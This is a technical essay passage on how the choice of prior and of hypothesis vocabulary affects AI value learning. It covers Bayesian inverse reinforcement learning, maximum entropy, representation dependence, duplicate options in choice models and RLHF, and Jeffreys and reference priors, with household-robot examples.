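A designer can also learn the prior from data on related tasks. If earlier robots have inferred the rewards of people in 500 homes, the distribution of those rewards can be the prior for the next home. This is probably the best option when the data exist. But the earlier robots needed priors too, and those priors still affect the results wherever people's behaviour fit more than one reward function.

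An inverse reinforcement learning method may rely on a prior even if its description doesn't include one. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's original algorithm picks the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that most earlier algorithms can also be understood as searches for the most probable reward function, and *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes these searches as using different priors and different models of behaviour.

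Which reward function is most probable can depend on how the designer labels the rewards. The same problem arose with the iron cubes, where a density that was flat over edge length was highest at the smallest volumes.

Ramachandran and Amir recommend planning with the *average* reward instead, and prove that this minimizes the expected loss from following the wrong policy. Choi and Kim object that the optimal policy for the average reward can fail to match the expert's behaviour. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that the average includes possibly infinitely many reward functions that don't fit the demonstrations. Each may be improbable, but together they can shift the average by an amount that depends on how much total probability the prior assigns them.

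### Sampling values instead of rewards

Some newer methods avoid searching through reward functions because it is slow. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm has to compute the long-run value of each action for every reward function it tries, which can mean solving a planning problem thousands of times. Bajgar and colleagues instead propose the long-run values directly and calculate the reward that would produce them, which takes a single step. On a grid with 144 states, their method took 0.77 seconds per effective sample, compared with 246 seconds for the original algorithm.

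This is a change of parametrization, so a prior that is uniform over rewards isn't uniform over long-run values. For grids with a finite number of states, Bajgar and colleagues make the correct conversion:

density of Q = density of R × det(I − γP)

Q lists the long-run value of every action in every state, R lists the matching rewards, and P now contains the probabilities of moving between state-action pairs under the optimal policy. This extends the relabelling rule from one quantity to many, with the determinant in place of |dx/dy|.

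They also report that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. That may be true of their experiments, but leaving it out can make a large difference in other cases. In the study and garden with γ = 0.9, the determinant is 0.01 when staying to read is optimal and 0.1 when leaving is. With the cube prior, staying to read is optimal with probability 0.35. Leaving out the determinant multiplies the odds by ten, which raises that probability to 0.84.

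The demonstrations probably explain this result. The determinant depends only on which policy is optimal, so if the demonstrations are good enough to identify that policy, the determinant is the same for every reward function that remains plausible, and it cancels out. Omitting the determinant matters most when there are few demonstrations, which is also when the prior matters most.

Bajgar and colleagues' algorithm for continuous environments has no determinant. It samples the settings of a neural network that estimates the long-run values, then applies the prior to the rewards those values imply at a selection of points. The method's actual prior must therefore depend partly on the network. They used one layer of 8 units for balancing a pendulum on a cart and two layers of 24 units for the moon landing. There is no reason to expect networks of different sizes to imply the same prior over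 rewards.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem. Its method, QVIRL, fits a probability distribution over long-run values, converts the whole distribution into one over rewards, and measures how far the result is from the prior over rewards. Because QVIRL makes this comparison over rewards, it doesn't need a separate correction for the change of parametrization. However, it relies on approximations, such as treating the value of the best action as Gaussian.

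The approximations seem to work well on small problems. In 100 random grids with Gaussian rewards, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90.1% of the time, compared with 52.1% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method that keeps only a single estimate of the long-run values. The true rewards came from a known distribution, so this tests how accurately the method calculates. A designer using it for a real person still has to choose the prior. The demonstrations in those grids covered at most 25 of the 64 states, so for most of the grid the agent had little information besides the prior.

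## Maximum entropy and dependence on representation

Ramachandran and Amir cited the principle of maximum entropy when they treated the rewards of different states as independent. Under this principle, an agent chooses the distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, from all those that fit what it knows. This extends the principle of indifference to agents that know something, such as an average, but the result still depends on how the hypotheses are listed.

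### Entropy and the uniform distribution

The entropy of a distribution that gives n hypotheses the probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

If one hypothesis has all the probability, the entropy is 0. With natural logarithms, two hypotheses at 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33, and two at 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69. Moving a little probability from a more probable hypothesis to a less probable one always raises the entropy, so entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal. With no constraints, the principle therefore gives the uniform distribution over whatever hypotheses someone listed. In the promise case, it gives the same credences as counting the listed hypotheses again.

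*Measure Selection* (Jaeger, 1998) describes the motivation for maximum entropy as a wish to assume as little as possible beyond the information given. The mathematical case for the principle is strong. Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská proved in 1990 that, among rules for choosing a single distribution, only maximum entropy meets a list of reasonable-looking requirements, such as ignoring irrelevant information.

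### A known average

Suppose an hour of quiet is worth as much to the user as k hours of company, and the digital assistant's designers consider 1, 2 and 4 as possible values of k. A survey of similar people found an average of 2, so the designers want a prior with that mean.

Among distributions with a fixed mean of k, the one with the highest entropy gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to e^(−λk), where λ is chosen to produce that mean. Here e^(−λ) is about 0.794, and the three probabilities are 0.436, 0.346 and 0.218.

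A designer then points out that people with k = 2 come in two kinds, those who want quiet for sleeping and those who want it for reading. Both kinds make the same trades. If the designers list them separately and maximize entropy again, the probability that k is 2 rises to 0.514. They could have split either of the other hypotheses instead:

| Hypothesis split in two | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
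| None | 0.436 | 0.346 | 0.218 |
| k = 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| k = 2 | 0.324 | 0.514 | 0.162 |
| k = 4 | 0.470 | 0.296 | 0.235 |

Under the constraint, splitting k = 1 raises the probability of both k = 1 and k = 4, because a distribution over these values has a mean of 2 only if k = 1 is exactly twice as probable as k = 4. The probability of k = 2 falls as a result.

The constraint also keeps some decisions from depending on how the hypotheses are split. If the assistant measures value in hours of company, an hour of quiet is worth 2 on average in every row, so splitting never changes which swaps it makes. If it measures value in hours of quiet, it needs the average of 1/k, which the survey didn't fix. Splitting k = 2 then raises the amount of company it requires in exchange for an hour of quiet from about 90 minutes to about 97.

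### Relative entropy and the base measure

Relative entropy compares a distribution p with a reference distribution m:

KL(p, m) = p₁ log(p₁/m₁) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/mₙ)

Relative entropy is zero when p and m are the same and positive otherwise. If m is uniform, minimizing relative entropy is the same as maximizing entropy, but m doesn't have to be uniform. If the designers give k = 1, k = 2 and k = 4 a reference weight of 1/3 each, and divide the weight for k = 2 between sleepers and readers, the answer goes back to 0.436, 0.346 and 0.218. This repairs the example, but only because the designers decided that the two kinds of people should share the weight of one hypothesis.

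With a continuous parameter, the designers can't avoid choosing a reference density m, called the base measure. The obvious formula for entropy, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, gives different answers when the parameter is relabelled, because relabelling changes the density p. Relative entropy avoids this because it uses the ratio p/m, and relabelling multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. With no constraints, however, the distribution closest to m is m itself, so the method returns the prior the designers put in.

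Constraints can reduce the influence of the base measure m. When k can take any value from 1/4 to 4, a base measure that is flat in k gives a probability of 0.53 that k is above 2, and one that is flat in log k gives 0.25. If the designers also require a mean of 2.125, the flat-in-k probability stays at 0.53, because that distribution already has this mean, and the flat-in-log-k probability rises to 0.54. The two distributions still differ on other probabilities, such as the probability that k is below 1/2, which is 0.07 for the first and 0.11 for the second.

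### Colourful objects and flying birds

Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, investigated whether any inference rule can avoid depending on how a problem is represented. They started from two examples in which maximum entropy gives different answers to the same question.

Suppose we know nothing about whether an object is colourful. If "colourful" is the only term in the vocabulary, maximum entropy gives it a probability of 1/2. Now suppose the vocabulary has "red", "blue" and "green" instead, and "colourful" means having at least one of these colours. An object can have several colours at once, so there are eight equally probable combinations. Seven of them include at least one colour, so the probability of "colourful" rises to 7/8.

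Values can combine in the same way. A team that knows nothing else about someone assigns a prior probability of 1/2 that fairness matters to them. If the team instead asks separately about fair outcomes, fair opportunities and fair procedures, it assigns a prior probability of 7/8 that at least one of them matters.

In the other example, we know that half of all birds fly. The terms "bird" and "fly" give four combinations. The uniform distribution over them already satisfies the constraint, so the probability that something is a bird is 1/2. Since every flying bird is a bird, the terms "bird" and "flying bird" give only three possibilities: a flying bird, a bird that doesn't fly, or not a bird. The uniform distribution satisfies the constraint again, but now the probability of "bird" is 2/3. The second vocabulary doesn't distinguish flying non-birds from other non-birds, so non-birds count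 as one possibility instead of two.

### What no rule can do

Halpern and Koller define an inference procedure as a rule that takes a set of constraints on probabilities and selects distributions that satisfy them. Its conclusions are the claims that hold in every distribution it selects. Logical entailment selects every distribution that satisfies the constraints, so it gives only conclusions that the constraints guarantee. Maximum entropy usually selects only one distribution.

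Their stricter requirement is *robustness*. Suppose someone adds a constraint, such as "an object is colourful if and only if it is red, blue or green", that links the original vocabulary to a new one. If the constraint doesn't rule out any distribution over the original vocabulary, a robust procedure's conclusions about that vocabulary stay the same.

Under three mild conditions on the constraints a procedure accepts, every robust procedure is *essentially entailment*. This means that if it concludes that a probability lies strictly between two bounds, the constraints already guarantee that the probability lies between those bounds or equals one of them. So the procedure can exclude the endpoints of the range the constraints guarantee, but it can't narrow the range any further.

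*Representation independence* is the weaker requirement that a procedure give matching answers under every faithful translation. A translation matches each claim in one vocabulary with a claim in another, preserving "and", "or" and "not". It is *faithful* if one claim implies another after translation exactly when it did before.

Halpern and Koller prove that such a procedure is still essentially entailment when all the information is *objective*, meaning that it consists only of statements given as true. If this information doesn't settle whether a claim is true, the procedure can conclude at most that the claim's probability is above 0 and below 1.

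Suppose a procedure with no information gives "colourful" a probability α between 0 and 1. In a vocabulary where each object is red, blue, green or colourless, translating "colourful" as "red" is faithful, so "red" must also have probability α, as must "blue" and "green". But translating "colourful" as "red, blue or green" is faithful too, so the three colours must have a *total* probability of α, which is impossible.

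The theorem about objective information doesn't extend to every kind of information, as the following procedure shows. When told only that some claim has a probability of at least 1/4, the procedure concludes that the probability is at least 1/3, and otherwise it just follows logic. It is hard to imagine a use for this procedure, but for finite sets of possibilities it is representation independent and still goes beyond entailment. An earlier version of the paper made a broader claim, which Jaeger refuted with a counterexample.

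Halpern and Koller also prove that no procedure can be representation independent if it assumes by default that unconnected matters are probabilistically independent. A designer who knows nothing that connects a person's concern for animals with their attitude to promises would naturally make this assumption and multiply the two probabilities.

For example, let p be "she cares about animals", with probability 0.3, and q be "she cares about promises", with probability 0.4. If p and q are independent, the probability that she cares about both or neither is 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54. A second designer could use p and this "both or neither" claim as the basic terms, since together they determine q. If this designer treats those two as independent, the probability that she cares about both animals and promises is 0.3 × 0.54, or about 0.16, whereas the first designer got 0.12. The results differ because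 claims that are independent in one vocabulary can be dependent in another.

### What this means for priors over values

A team with no evidence about which moral theory is right, or with evidence that only rules some theories out, has at most objective information. Suppose it uses a rule, whether maximum entropy or another, to turn this information into a probability for duty. If the rule gives anything more informative than "above 0 and below 1", it will give a different answer in some equivalent vocabulary.

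The theorem is about rules that must work for every vocabulary, not about individual priors. If a team has some other reason to give duty a probability of 0.4, it can translate that number into any vocabulary, and Bayes' rule will then give matching results in all of them. The theorem also doesn't imply that all priors are equally reasonable.

One could also reject some of the translations. Replacing "utilitarianism" with "one of these three versions of utilitarianism" keeps its meaning, but replacing it with just one version doesn't. The proof needs both kinds of translation, and both count as faithful because faithfulness depends only on logical structure. Halpern and Koller consider translations like these very natural, but they agree that a rule needn't give the same answers after every change of vocabulary. They would allow a change from "colourful" to "red, blue or green", but not from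 "red" to "sparrow".

They also consider the view that dependence on vocabulary is harmless because a designer's choice of terms carries information. This is plausible when the designer chose the terms based on what they know. But it seems unreasonable for two agents that haven't observed anything yet to disagree about the distance to a tree because they have different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, or to change their minds when they swap sensors. It seems just as odd for two household robots to disagree about how much someone values quiet because one has a longer list of hobbies in its software.

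### Invariance under some changes

The compromise is to decide in advance which changes of vocabulary shouldn't matter. Halpern and Koller start with a set of priors for each vocabulary and update each prior by minimizing relative entropy. They prove that this procedure is invariant under a faithful translation exactly when the two starting sets match under that translation. The designers only have to check the priors, because updating preserves any match.

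Maximum entropy is the special case where the set of priors contains only the uniform prior, so it fails exactly when the uniform priors before and after possibilities are divided don't match. This problem does not arise when every possibility is divided into the same number of new ones. In the promise case, for example, splitting both duty and utilitarianism in two left each with a probability of one half.

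To get invariance under *all* faithful translations, the designers would have to include every prior that gives each open possibility a probability above 0 and below 1, which brings them back to essential entailment. Halpern and Koller propose an intermediate set, containing every prior that treats separate groups of terms as independent, whatever probabilities it assigns within each group. A team could then redescribe attitudes to animals or attitudes to promises as finely as it liked without affecting the results, but it couldn't use a term like "both or neither", which mixes the groups.

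This seems right for a value-learning system, because designers often know which distinctions are just bookkeeping. But the set of priors doesn't indicate how likely someone is to care about animals. It only keeps that probability from being set accidentally by the choice of vocabulary.

### Atomicity and Jaeger's repair

Paris had already proposed a related requirement, the *atomicity principle*, in 1994. Under this principle, replacing a basic term with a compound expression from a new language shouldn't change the inferred probabilities. Paris proved that no rule that always selects a single distribution can satisfy it.

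Jaeger illustrates the principle with life on Mars. If we know only that the probability of life there is at most 0.9, maximum entropy gives 0.5. If we describe life as "plant life or animal life" and keep the same bound, it gives 0.75. Paris and Vencovská later argued that atomicity isn't a reasonable requirement, because the choice of representation is relevant information. For moral theories, this reply is only as strong as the reason for describing them in a particular vocabulary.

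Jaeger also questions whether maximum entropy is the best rule to start from. Suppose we hear that a biased coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Maximum entropy selects 0.6, the value closest to one half. The *centre of mass* rule averages all the permitted distributions and gives 0.75. This value seems more sensible if the range came from a series of tosses, because the observed frequency was probably near the middle. But centre of mass is even more sensitive to vocabulary than maximum entropy. Adding the term "this coin is a quarter" changes the probability of heads, even when we know nothing about whether the coin is one.

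Jaeger's repair works with either rule. It finds the coarsest partition that can express the constraints, applies the rule to that partition, and leaves open how probability is divided within each cell. Modified maximum entropy assigns life on Mars a probability of 0.5 in both languages. In the promise case, if the only constraint is that utilitarianism has a probability of at most 0.9, the modified rule assigns utilitarianism 0.5 however many versions of it the team lists, and leaves open how that 0.5 is divided among them.

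The modified rule is somewhat less precise and less stable than the original. With no constraints, the coarsest partition has only one cell, so the modified rule allows every distribution. If the team adds the constraint that utilitarianism's probability is at most 0.999, that probability jumps to exactly 0.5. Jaeger justifies such jumps by arguing that mentioning a hypothesis in a constraint introduces it as a concept that the rule has to take into account.

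The modified rule ignores distinctions that the vocabulary allows but no one has said anything about, so its results depend heavily on what people happen to mention. If the team instead says that *each* of two versions of utilitarianism has a probability of at most 0.999, the coarsest partition has three cells and utilitarianism gets 2/3, even though that statement rules out almost nothing.

### Near-identical options in models of choice

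Maximum entropy also affects value learning through the model of how people act. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) summarizes the best-known version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The method considers distributions over trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. It selects one that matches the average features of an expert's demonstrations and is otherwise as random as possible. The result is

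P(trajectory) = e^(reward of trajectory) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(reward) over all the possible trajectories. This is the same calculation as for k, with trajectories in place of value hypotheses. Here it supplies P(E | H), the probability of the behaviour given a reward function, instead of the prior over reward functions. But an extra entry in the list still adds an extra term to the sum.

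Economists derived the same formula in a different way. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it also describes people who always choose what is best for them, if each option's value includes a random part that the observer can't see. These random parts have to be independent across options, which is implausible for two nearly identical routes, since whatever makes one attractive today probably makes the other attractive too.

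Under this formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on what else is available, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out a problem with this property in 1960, which *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) illustrates with buses. If half of a population prefers red buses to blue ones, and people are evenly split between two makes of red bus, the formula implies that two thirds prefer one of the red buses to a blue one.

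In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested the formula on people choosing a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of those who chose one of them went left. A separate group of 37 people saw one path on the left and three similar ones on the right. The formula predicted that 23% of them would go left, but 41% did, a statistically significant difference. People treated the three paths on the right more like one option than like three.

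The error affects what a robot learns about people's values. Listing near-duplicate paths raises the predicted probability of their side, so when people choose that side less often than predicted, the robot infers that they like it less. Suppose someone has no preference between left and right and goes left half the time. If the robot's list has one path on the left and three on the right, the formula fits this behaviour only if the person values the left path more than each right path by log 3, or about 1.1 units of reward. More observations make the robot more confident in this mistake. For the 41% in the study, the same calculation makes the left path about twice as attractive as each right path, although the people who saw only one good path per side slightly preferred the right.

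Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each trajectory's e^(reward) by a measure of how many similar trajectories there are. With this correction, their model predicted that 47.5% would go left in the second group, which didn't differ significantly from the observed 41%. The correction needs a definition of similarity, which they base on a list of features chosen beforehand. It had mixed results with a real robot arm carrying a mug. In two of three tasks, when the robot learned from a single demonstration, its conclusions depended less on which alternative trajectories the computer sampled than they did with the original formula. When the robot pooled the demonstrations of all 12 participants, its conclusions depended more on the sample.

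Language models can inherit the same bias from human feedback. In the usual method, people choose between answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) consider a case where 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. If a question comes with two answers of the more popular kind and one of the less popular kind, the first two each get 30% of the choices and the third gets 40%. The reward model therefore scores the less popular answer higher by log(4/3).

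They then tried this with real reward models and simulated annotators, who preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. When each training question came with one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. With three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, accuracy fell below 50%. The common practice of comparing pairs of answers largely avoids the problem, but Xu and colleagues warn that small changes to this practice can bring it back. Methods for clone-robust preference learning try to remove the effect of such duplicates directly.

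Sometimes the list of options comes from other software. Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, studied models that choose from a supplied list, for example to work out what a bank customer wants. Adding five paraphrases of a single wrong option cut accuracy from 96% to 57% in the worst case. They tried estimating how many near-copies each option has and subtracting the logarithm of that estimate from the option's score. This completely cancels the effect of exact copies. With paraphrases, it raised accuracy from 57% to 74% in a model that scores each option separately.

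The correction didn't work for a model that reads all the options together. In 32 of 100 questions, the repeated wrong option had already overtaken the right one in the model's scores before the formula turned them into probabilities, and the correction didn't fix any of these.

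## Jeffreys priors and reference priors

Relative entropy doesn't depend on how hypotheses are labelled, but it needs a base measure, which the designers had to supply in the examples so far. *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (Jeffreys, 1946) calculates one from the model of the data. Designers who label a value parameter differently then get the same prior, as long as they agree on what the agent will observe and how those observations depend on the person's values.

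### Fisher information

Let p(x | θ) be the probability of data x when the parameter has the value θ. The Fisher information is

I(θ) = average of (d log p(x | θ) / dθ)²

where the average is over the data that θ makes probable. It is large where a small change in θ would make a big difference to the data, and zero where it would make none. The Jeffreys prior has a density proportional to √I(θ).

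In *Far from Asymptopia*, Abbott and Machta (2022) explain the square root in terms of distance. Adding up √I(θ) along a range of parameter values gives the range's length in standard deviations, and a range of length L contains about L values that we can tell apart using the data. So a Jeffreys prior is also uniform, but over distinguishable steps in θ.

The proof that labels don't matter takes three lines. Suppose a second designer labels the same possibilities with φ. By the chain rule,

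d log p / dφ = (d log p / dθ) × (dθ/dφ)

Squaring and averaging gives I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)², and taking the square root gives

√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

This is the relabelling rule for densities that applied to the iron cubes. The second designer can calculate a Jeffreys prior for φ directly or convert the first designer's prior for θ, and the results will agree.

### A choice between tea and coffee

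Suppose a robot offers someone tea or coffee every morning. Let u be the value of tea to her minus the value of coffee, and let the probability that she picks tea be p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The Fisher information about p from one choice is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the Jeffreys density over p is

1 / (π√(p(1 − p)))

This is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, which is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises steeply towards 0 and 1. Converting it to u gives

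√(p(1 − p)) / π = 1 / (π(e^(u/2) + e^(−u/2)))

which is a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. Plotted over p, the prior seems to favour strong preferences, and plotted over u, it seems to favour mild ones, but it is the same prior.

The bell shape reflects how much the robot can learn from choices at each value of u. Moving from u = 0 to u = 1 raises the probability of tea from 50% to 73%, and about four mornings separate those two values by one standard deviation. Moving from u = 5 to u = 6 raises it only from 99.3% to 99.8%, and the same separation takes about 240 mornings. The Jeffreys prior gives the first interval about 7.5 times as much probability as the second.

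In *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, Whelan (2017) compares the Jeffreys prior with two other priors for the same situation. One is uniform over p, which gives a narrower bell curve over u than the Jeffreys prior does. The other is uniform over u and has an infinite integral, so the table below limits u to a finite range.

| Prior | Chance that she picks one drink over 90% of the time | Chance of a second tea after one tea | Average u after ten teas in ten mornings |
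|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over p | 0.20 | 0.67 | 2.9 |
| Jeffreys | 0.41 | 0.75 | 4.3 |
| Uniform over u, from −10 to 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 6.3 |
| Uniform over u, from −100 to 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 51.4 |

The last row shows that a wide range for u amounts to near certainty that she has an overwhelming preference, even though a designer might choose that range to avoid assuming anything.

The uniform prior over p and the Jeffreys prior soon give similar estimates of p. After eight teas in ten mornings, the estimates are 0.75 and 0.77, and after eighty in a hundred they are both about 0.80. Their estimates of u differ for longer when the robot's owner always picks the same drink, because ten teas in a row fit both a 99% and a 99.99% probability of choosing tea. If making tea after those ten mornings would use up 4 units of something else she values, a robot that averages over u makes it under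 the Jeffreys prior but not under the uniform prior over p.

Maximum entropy can't settle the choice between these priors because, as Whelan points out, it selects the uniform prior over p only if the base measure is uniform over p too.

### Reference priors

The statistician José Bernardo proposed a more general rule in 1979. It starts from the information that an agent can expect to get from an experiment:

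expected information = average over possible data of KL(posterior, prior)

Expected information measures how far, on average, the data will move the agent's credences from its prior to its posterior, which is its distribution after seeing the data. It is zero for an agent that is already certain of one value. Bernardo's *reference prior* maximizes expected information when the experiment is repeated without limit.

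With a continuous parameter, an agent would need infinitely much information to learn the exact value, so the expected information to be maximized has no finite limit as the repetitions increase. *The formal definition of reference priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) solves this by comparing priors with each other. As the repetitions increase, the reference prior must yield at least as much expected information as any rival on every bounded range of the parameter. The paper also requires that a prior with an infinite total give nearly the same results, on average, as the same prior cut off at wide limits.

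Expected information doesn't depend on labels, so the reference prior doesn't either. Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron worked out conditions under which the reference prior for a single parameter is the Jeffreys prior. The robot's reference prior for tea is therefore Beta(1/2, 1/2). With several parameters, Berger and colleagues recommend maximizing information about one at a time, because maximizing it for all of them at once can lead to paradoxes. The designers then have to decide which aspects of a person's values to handle first.

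### Two theories that predict the same answers

Reference priors also work for a finite list. Suppose the team from the promise case wants to know whether a client holds the duty-based theory D or one of the two versions of utilitarianism, U₁ and U₂, and plans to ask her about other moral cases. She gives the duty-based answer 80% of the time if she holds D and 20% of the time if she holds either version of utilitarianism.

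Let d be the credence in D. The probability of a duty-based answer is 0.8d + 0.2(1 − d), however the team divides the rest between U₁ and U₂. One question then provides 0.25 bits of expected information if d is 1/3, and 0.28 bits if d is 1/2, which is the maximum. (A bit is what you learn from the result of a fair coin toss.) With an unlimited number of questions, the expected information approaches

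−d log d − (1 − d) log(1 − d)

and this is also highest when d is 1/2. So D gets 1/2, and the two versions of utilitarianism share the other half. The division between them doesn't appear in the formula, so the rule allows 1/4 each, or 1/2 and 0, or anything in between.

With these credences the agent keeps its promise, as it did when the team divided utilitarianism's half instead of counting the hypotheses again. For finite lists, the rule gives equal credence to each *class* of hypotheses that the data can distinguish from the others. This is an attractive way to handle clones because nobody has to notice them first. Bernardo's *Cryptic Issues on Statistical Inference* describes maximum entropy as a special case of the method, and here it applies to the two classes instead of the three hypotheses.

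A reference prior counts near-duplicates as separate hypotheses, however. Suppose a client who holds U₂ gives the duty-based answer 21% of the time instead of 20%. The team would need about 1,600 answers to put the two versions one standard deviation apart. But a reference prior is calculated for unlimited data, which would separate them, so each of the three hypotheses now gets 1/3. If both versions still favour breaking the promise as strongly as before, the agent breaks it. The difference of one percentage point lowers D's prior probability from 1/2 to 1/3, and a difference of a thousandth of a point would do the same.

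### How the questions affect the prior

Suppose the digital assistant plans to ask its user for k, the number of hours of company worth as much to her as an hour of quiet, which is again between 1/4 and 4. If the errors in her answer are the same size in hours whatever k is, the Jeffreys prior is uniform over k, and the probability that k is above 2 is 8/15. If the errors are proportional to k, the Jeffreys prior is uniform over log k, and the probability is 1/4. The choice between the two priors therefore depends on how people make mistakes, which psychologists could investigate.

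But the assistant could also offer her a choice between an hour of quiet and c hours of company. Suppose the odds that she picks quiet are k to c. The assistant learns most about k from her choice when she is nearly indifferent, so the Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values of k near c. The table shows the resulting probability that k is above 2. The last column is for someone who chooses more consistently, with odds of (k/c)⁵.

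| Company offered against an hour of quiet | Odds of k/c | Odds of (k/c)⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 1 hour | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 4 hours | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The designers know the same things about her in every row, but a designer who changes the question from one hour to four hours would have to raise the probability that k is above 2 from 0.10 to 0.78 before she has answered anything.

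A Jeffreys prior can even depend on the plan for when to stop observing. Suppose one robot plans to watch for a single morning, and another plans to watch until the first time she picks tea. She picks tea on the first morning, so both robots see the same thing. The first robot then puts the probability of tea on the next morning at 0.75, and the second puts it at 0.67. The second robot's Jeffreys prior gives more weight to low values of p, because its plan would have involved more mornings if she rarely drank tea, and so would have provided more information about those values.

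Defenders of the method can accept all of this. *Reference Analysis* (Bernardo, 2005) calls an analysis "objective" only in the sense that it depends on nothing but the assumed model and the observed data. On this view, a reference prior is a convention for reporting what an experiment shows, so it is unsurprising that different experiments need different conventions. The prior also stays the same if the assistant asks the same question ten times instead of once, because repetition multiplies the Fisher information by the same factor at every parameter value.

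That seems a good defence for a scientist who publishes one study. It works less well for a household robot, which has to combine choices, remarks and complaints over many years and act on the result. If its designers add a microphone in the second year, the Jeffreys prior for what it can now observe differs from the one it started with. The robot can keep the old prior, which is no longer the Jeffreys prior for its observations, or switch to the new one and so change its credences without any evidence about the person.

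### Values that the planned data can't separate

A Jeffreys or reference prior depends on value hypotheses only through the data they predict. It therefore treats hypotheses as one if they make the same predictions about all the planned data, although they may disagree about situations the data don't cover.

In the earlier example of the hall, the kitchen is behind the left door and a storeroom is behind the right. A robot watches which door a person uses each day and has three hypotheses about what she wants. She may want to reach the kitchen, she may like the left door itself because it is easier to push, or she may want to reach the storeroom. The first two hypotheses predict the same choices, so a reference prior assigns probability 1/2 to the storeroom hypothesis and 1/2 to the other two combined, divided between them in any proportion.

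She goes left every day for two weeks, so the storeroom hypothesis loses nearly all its credence. The kitchen and door hypotheses both predict that she goes left, so the odds between them stay where the designers set them. Then a builder swaps the two rooms, and the robot has to decide which door to hold open for her. If it has more credence in the kitchen hypothesis, it should choose the right door, and otherwise the left. The reference prior fixed the initial credence in the storeroom hypothesis, which two weeks of evidence would have overwhelmed anyway, but left open the odds between the other two, which now determine what the robot does.

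If the designers included a question about swapped rooms in their plan, all three hypotheses would make different predictions and get 1/3 each. But the designers would have to anticipate the builder, and a house can change in many other ways.

Reward functions have a continuous version of the same problem. Shaping a reward function leaves its predicted choices unchanged, so the Fisher information is zero in every direction that corresponds to shaping. With many parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix, and the Jeffreys density is proportional to the square root of its determinant. Zero information in even one direction makes the determinant zero, so the density is zero for every reward function. The formula provides no prior until the designers remove those directions, for example by giving a single label to all the reward functions that differ only by shaping.

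### Details that the data barely constrain

Parameter directions about which the data carry little information can be worse than directions about which they carry none, because the formula still gives a prior. The determinant measures volume across all the model's dimensions, including those too thin for the data to reveal. Abbott and Machta show that these thin dimensions can distort the prior for the parameters that matter.

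Their simplest example is a cone, which a value-learning version makes easier to picture. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be how much someone cares about quiet. The designers also include n parameters for details, such as which rooms should be quiet and at what time of day. The details slightly affect her choices, in proportion to θ, but too little for the planned data to reveal. Each detail then contributes a factor of θ to the volume, so the Jeffreys density for θ is proportional to θⁿ. The probability that θ is above 1/2 is

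1 − (1/2)^(n+1)

The robot's probability that she cares a lot about quiet is 0.5 with no details in the model, 0.75 with one, and 0.98 with five. A designer who adds five details that nobody will ever observe therefore makes the robot almost sure that she does.

In their main test, Abbott and Machta used a model of radioactive decay that sums exponential curves. They fitted versions with 1 to 26 decay rates to measurements at the same 26 times, with the same noise level. With three rates, the Jeffreys prior gave a reasonable fit. With 26, it pulled the estimates more than 20 standard deviations away from the best fit, and the expected information fell below one bit. A log-normal prior, which they chose without much justification, also got worse as they added rates, but it did better than the Jeffreys prior when there were many.

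Enough data would solve the problem, but collecting it is often impractical. Abbott and Machta say that scientific models commonly have some directions 10⁻¹⁰ times as important as the most important one. An experimenter would have to repeat the experiment 10²⁰ times to make up for that. Their examples come from physics and biochemistry, so they don't show how badly a Jeffreys prior would do with rewards. But a few hundred observed choices would barely constrain many of the directions in a reward function with thousands of parameters, so there is reason to expect a similar problem.

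### Priors for a limited amount of data

The trouble comes from assuming unlimited data, so one could instead maximize the expected information from the data the agent will actually get. Abbott and Machta recommend this, and in their decay model the extra rates barely affected the resulting prior. They describe this as a new kind of invariance, in which predictions don't depend on details that nobody can observe.

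Suppose an opponent picks the true parameter value, and your loss is the relative entropy between the distribution of data under that value and the distribution you predicted. The prior that maximizes expected information also minimizes your largest possible loss. Williamson defends equal credences with a similar argument, but this one measures loss on predicted data, so it doesn't depend on how the hypotheses are listed.

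The drawback is that the resulting beliefs are strange. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2017) derives the prior that maximizes the expected information from the data, using the example of a biased coin that lands heads with probability p. If the coin will be tossed only once, this prior gives 1/2 to p = 0 and 1/2 to p = 1. Likewise, a robot that will watch a single morning starts out sure that she always picks the same drink. If she picks tea, the robot becomes certain that she will pick tea forever. If she then picks coffee the next day, the robot can't update, because it gave that choice probability zero and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

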